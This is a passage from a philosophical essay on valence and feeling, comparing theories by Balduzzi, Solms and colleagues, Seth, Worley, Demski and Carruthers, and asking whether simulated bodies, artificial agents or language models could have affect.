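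Balduzzi's results on learning are more informative. He trained the simulated body to keep its reserve and tissue in good condition, and let it learn how strongly its receptors should suppress its activity. It learned to guard the injured part and to rest, and an injury hurt more when repairing it took more energy. When hunger could also affect this response, all ten versions of the body learned to rest less when injured if they were also hungry. This reduced the pain from the receptors, but the bodies lost tissue. Balduzzi did not specify how much each injury should hurt, but he chose the training goal, so the body's stake in survival came from him.

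Like the other definitions based on a rate, this one makes constant states neutral. Balduzzi replies that weak constant pain does fade, while stronger pain tends to intensify as the nervous system becomes more sensitive, so its signals keep changing. He accepts that pain which persisted while its signals stayed constant would count against his theory. Pain that stays much the same for years may be such a case, though researchers would have to check whether its signals stay constant too. Pleasant drowsiness is another difficulty, because signals from the gut after a large dinner may help make a person sleepy and less responsive, which on his theory should feel bad. Balduzzi could answer that the signal of a full reserve outweighs them.

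He concludes that language models have no valence. Cutting the power would make a model less responsive, but nothing the model does affects its power supply, and it has no internal signal of that supply. Training doesn't give it valence either, because its developers impose the training objective from outside. Even a robot that recharges itself would not be self-sustaining if it ran at full strength until the battery cut out. It would be self-sustaining if it had learned to recharge and its responsiveness fell smoothly as an internal signal of its charge fell. Whether it had valence would then depend on whether it was also a single subject. An engineer could turn the first robot into the second by adding a power-saving mode, and it is hard to believe that this could determine whether a robot can have valence.

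### Preferences that work against survival

A theory that bases values on survival has to account for agents that prefer things that kill them. Sometimes the agent's signals mislead it. When Balduzzi trained the simulated body to maximise λ itself, including the effect of the pain signal, it learned to become more active when injured. The injury felt good at first, but the reserve soon collapsed and the body lost the tissue. Balduzzi calls this body a "wirehead", a term for an agent that stimulates its own reward system instead of getting what the reward is for. Opioids have a similar but milder effect when they bring relief while the damage continues. In these cases, survival provides a standard for calling a good feeling mistaken.

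Other cases don't involve a mistake. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. A parent in a famine may give her last food to her child, knowing that she will starve without it. If her values come from her own survival, she is acting against them, but she would probably say that she is doing what matters most to her.

One reply is that the bee's colony or the parent's genes survive. Natural selection does explain these preferences, as it explains priors in active inference. But Jonas wanted to derive norms from an individual's own effort to continue, which the bee and the parent are giving up. Genes make no such effort, since they don't metabolise or look for food.

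Di Paolo has suggested that habits can also sustain themselves and have their own norms. Smoking creates the craving that leads to the next cigarette, for example, and the habit dies out if the smoker stops for long enough. This helps to explain how someone can care about things that do nothing for her metabolism, such as being a good parent. But it also means that the smoking habit may count as a source of value, as the smoker's lungs do. If she wishes she didn't crave cigarettes, we have to know what she values before we can decide which of these self-sustaining processes has norms that count as her own.

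### Feeling as uncertainty about one's needs

Mark Solms, a South African neuropsychologist and psychoanalyst, holds that affect is the basic form of consciousness and that a feeling is experienced uncertainty about meeting a need. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) explain the function of feeling with the example of animals trapped in a burning building. Breathing is normally automatic, but here the air contains too little oxygen. Animals that relied on reflexes would act more or less at random, and only the lucky ones would escape. An animal that could register whether each move was making things better or worse could change course in time. This account also explains why people seldom notice their breathing until something interferes with it.

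Solms and colleagues argue that such an animal has experiences and not just signals. A lack of oxygen is bad for the animal but not for the universe, so its badness exists only from the animal's point of view. The animal's needs also differ in kind. If 8/10 of overheating and 8/10 of suffocation added up to 16/20 of need, the animal could reduce the total by moving away from the flames, and then suffocate. It has to track the two needs separately, and Solms and colleagues think this may be why different feelings have different qualities. The animal also cannot attend to every need at once, so it feels only the most pressing ones. A lecturer, for example, may not notice a full bladder until the lecture ends.

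These are good reasons for an animal to keep separate signals about its needs and to prioritise them, but weaker reasons to think that it feels anything. A spreadsheet keeps height and weight in separate columns, and an operating system gives the most urgent programs priority. Solms and colleagues reply that a feeling is just a subjective state with valence, a distinctive quality and priority over other states, if we understand these words in a deflationary sense. A system with these features then has feelings by definition, and a critic can ask whether the definition leaves out the experience she wanted explained.

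Solms and colleagues' comparison with colour is more persuasive. If red looked to one person as green looks to another, neither would have to behave differently, but someone whose pleasure felt like another person's pain would make choices that shortened her life. Pleasure and pain therefore seem more closely tied to their functions than colours are. But they concede in a footnote that this only limits how an affect can feel *if* it is conscious. It doesn't show that an unconscious process couldn't have the same function.

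### The place preference test

In a straw poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers who study consciousness in animals and machines chose "hedonic place preference" as the most convincing single test for consciousness. Many animals return to a place where they have found food, but reflexes and conditioning can explain this. Zebrafish also return to a place where they have received drugs such as cocaine, which don't nourish them and which natural selection didn't prepare them to seek. The natural explanation is that they like or want the feeling.

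Solms and colleagues predict that their artificial agent would behave in the same way, but they do not report running the test, and they refer to "putative results". The agent is a program that has to meet three needs in a virtual world, and its designers built in a preference for meeting them. The same group produced the foragers that survived longer when they sensed their most urgent need more accurately. The agent receives only limited signals from its simulated body and surroundings. If it received signals that used to occur when a need was met, it would wrongly infer that the place was helping it, and go back.

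A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that, from past experience, the agent is 90% confident that a visit has fed it. If each reading of its hunger is independent and correct only 65% of the time, one reading of "still hungry" lowers its confidence to 83%, and four in a row lower it below 50%. If each reading were correct 99% of the time, a single "still hungry" would lower its confidence to 8%. The agent would keep returning because its hunger readings were unreliable, and the calculation is the same whether or not the agent feels anything.

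Solms and colleagues accept that passing the test would not be enough to show that a system feels, because a "zombie", which feels nothing, could pass if a faulty sensor registered cocaine as food. They think the mechanism matters more than the behaviour, and that a simpler case would do just as well, in which someone nudges the agent away from its preferred state and it has to infer its condition. It is awkward that they don't treat the test as decisive, because they had wanted researchers to agree on one in advance so that sceptics couldn't change the standard afterwards.

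The paper contrasts its agent with a zombie that has no felt uncertainty, which would notice at once that the place had no food and stop going there. But the agent's uncertainty explains its return whether or not the agent feels it. A zombie with the same poor senses and the same beliefs would return just as often. According to a technical note in the paper, the agent's uncertainty is a property of its beliefs, not something the agent observes or represents. This makes it unclear in what sense the agent could feel it.

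They have a better answer to the complaint that the designers programmed the agent's preferences. Evolution also gave people preferences, and addictive drugs hijack those preferences in much the same way, yet nobody concludes that people with addictions feel nothing. Knowing where a preference came from doesn't show that it is unconscious.

### Does the agent have to be alive?

Other researchers who use active inference draw a weaker conclusion from it. Whyte and colleagues, who include Friston and Anil Seth, hold that what a person is conscious of can change only if her brain changes its beliefs about the world, the body or itself. On their view, beliefs can also change without any change in experience, and a creature could do everything by active inference without being conscious.

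Whyte and colleagues add that a conscious belief, unlike an unconscious one, must be able to inform a choice between distinct alternatives, such as whether to report hearing a sound. It must be precise enough to tell the alternatives apart, and last longer than the momentary changes in sensory input that drive a reflex. This requirement for precision can fit with Solms's emphasis on uncertainty, because an animal may be sure that it is suffocating but unsure what to do. Whyte and colleagues consider their condition necessary and sufficient in humans and animals with similar brains, but remain agnostic about very different systems. The artificial agent may well meet the condition, since its beliefs about its needs guide its choice between plans, but that would tell us about its feelings only if the condition also applies to computer programs.

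Seth doubts that a stake in survival makes an evaluation felt. His biological naturalism holds that consciousness depends on properties of living things, and not only on the computations they carry out. Solms and colleagues reply that the principles Seth uses to explain affect, such as active inference and feedback control, don't depend on any particular material. They add that he accepts that physical robots could have real needs for energy and structural repair, and they read him as also accepting that such robots would be artificially alive and conscious.

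But Seth's concession is about robots with bodies, and the agent's body is simulated. Solms and colleagues write that the agent moves towards "its own oblivion" when it makes a wrong inference about its needs, but if it "dies", the computer is unharmed and can run the program again. Balduzzi avoids this problem by applying his hypothesis to the body he is modelling, not to the simulation. He points out that the computer gets its power from outside and so doesn't sustain itself. Someone who thinks the agent feels something could reply that it has a stake within its virtual world, but so does a video-game character whose health can run out. They would have to argue that the agent feels something because of how it infers its needs, not because it can die.

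Sinmez and colleagues use a stricter rule in assessing evidence about animals. They count a mechanism as evidence of information processing, but not as sufficient evidence of feeling, if engineers could build it into an artificial system without independent evidence that the system had experiences. This is reasonable for animals, because anatomy, physiology and responses to drugs can provide further evidence. An artificial agent may be unable to satisfy the rule, because engineers built every mechanism in it. Sinmez and colleagues allow for this by not assuming that artificial systems are unconscious, so an agent's failure to meet their standard would leave open whether it has feelings.

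### The argument from introspection

Worley based his case for tracing values to error signals partly on examining his own feelings. He observed that every experience seems to have a pleasant, unpleasant or neutral tone. He found the same idea in the abhidharma, a Buddhist analysis of the mind in which this tone arises immediately after something contacts the senses. He thought his own experience of meditation confirmed it. He took these tones to be the signals of the mind's control systems, and was willing to call his position a kind of "cybernetic panpsychism", on which minds differ from simpler control systems mainly in complexity.

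The observation is hard to refute as it stands, because any experience that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant counts as neutral. To support the theory, a neutral tone would have to be something people can notice, not just the absence of the other two. Experienced meditators may be able to tell the difference, but people who have learned to look for three tones may also be more likely to find them.

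Abram Demski largely accepted the observation and thought it fitted a hierarchy of controllers, but it didn't suggest to him that those controllers minimise prediction error. He also had a reservation about the hierarchy, because people have no conscious access to most of what happens in their neural circuits and can report only the information that reaches the systems responsible for reporting. A controller has a goal and a measure of how well it is doing, but even if every controller evaluated its input, he saw no reason to expect people to notice. For example, the body constantly regulates blood pressure, yet most people with high blood pressure have no symptoms. Worley thought this was a good point and hoped better brain imaging would settle it.

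Demski's reply doesn't prove that unreported controllers feel nothing, because a part of the nervous system could in principle have experiences that the person cannot report. But introspection couldn't reveal those experiences, so it doesn't support the claim that every error signal comes with a feeling.

### Does valence represent value?

Carruthers's view of valence doesn't require every evaluation to be conscious. In a 2018 paper, which *Values, Valence, and Alignment* quotes, he argues that the valence of pain is a perception-like representation of something as bad, and the valence of pleasure a representation of something as good. An animal can represent something as bad without having the concept of badness. He compares this to how animals and infants perceive approximate numbers. An animal can see that there are about thirty dots on a screen, and tell thirty from forty but not from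 thirty-five, without having the concept of thirty.

Carruthers cites evidence that a single system handles very different goods and harms. Paracetamol can dull grief and pleasure as well as physical pain. Placebos seem to affect pain and pleasure through the same mechanisms. Moderate pain can even feel pleasant when people expected something worse, which fits theories that define valence relative to expectation. In 2018, Carruthers placed good and bad on one continuum of seeming value, but he had abandoned that position by the time he wrote *On Valence*. Valence could still represent value even if the brain represented good and bad separately.

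One alternative, which Carruthers calls the hedonic account, is that valence is itself value, so a pleasant state is good just because it is pleasant. Another is Worley's constructive account, on which values are the experience of the brain adding up its valence signals. The three accounts differ on the case of someone who walks on a broken ankle because morphine has stopped the pain. For Carruthers, her comfort misrepresents the state of her ankle. On the hedonic account, the comfort is good in itself, and the walking is bad only if it leads to more pain or less pleasure later. Worley would look at all her valence signals, so if she worries about the ankle, that counts against walking too.

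On Carruthers's account, valence must have something good or bad to represent. Jonas's argument could supply it in the case of the ankle, because an animal that can't walk has more trouble staying alive. It works less well for the parent in the famine, because her distress at her child's hunger is not an error about her own survival. If that distress represents something bad, the badness must have another source.

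The hedonic account makes value depend on feeling. If only pleasant experience is good, nothing can be good for a houseplant, and an animal's survival matters only for the experiences it allows. Worley also includes experience in his definition of values, so a machine that added up the same signals without experiencing anything would have preferences but no values. Carruthers's account separates value from feeling, since an animal's nervous system could correctly represent an injury as bad, and make the animal protect the injured part, without the animal feeling any pain.
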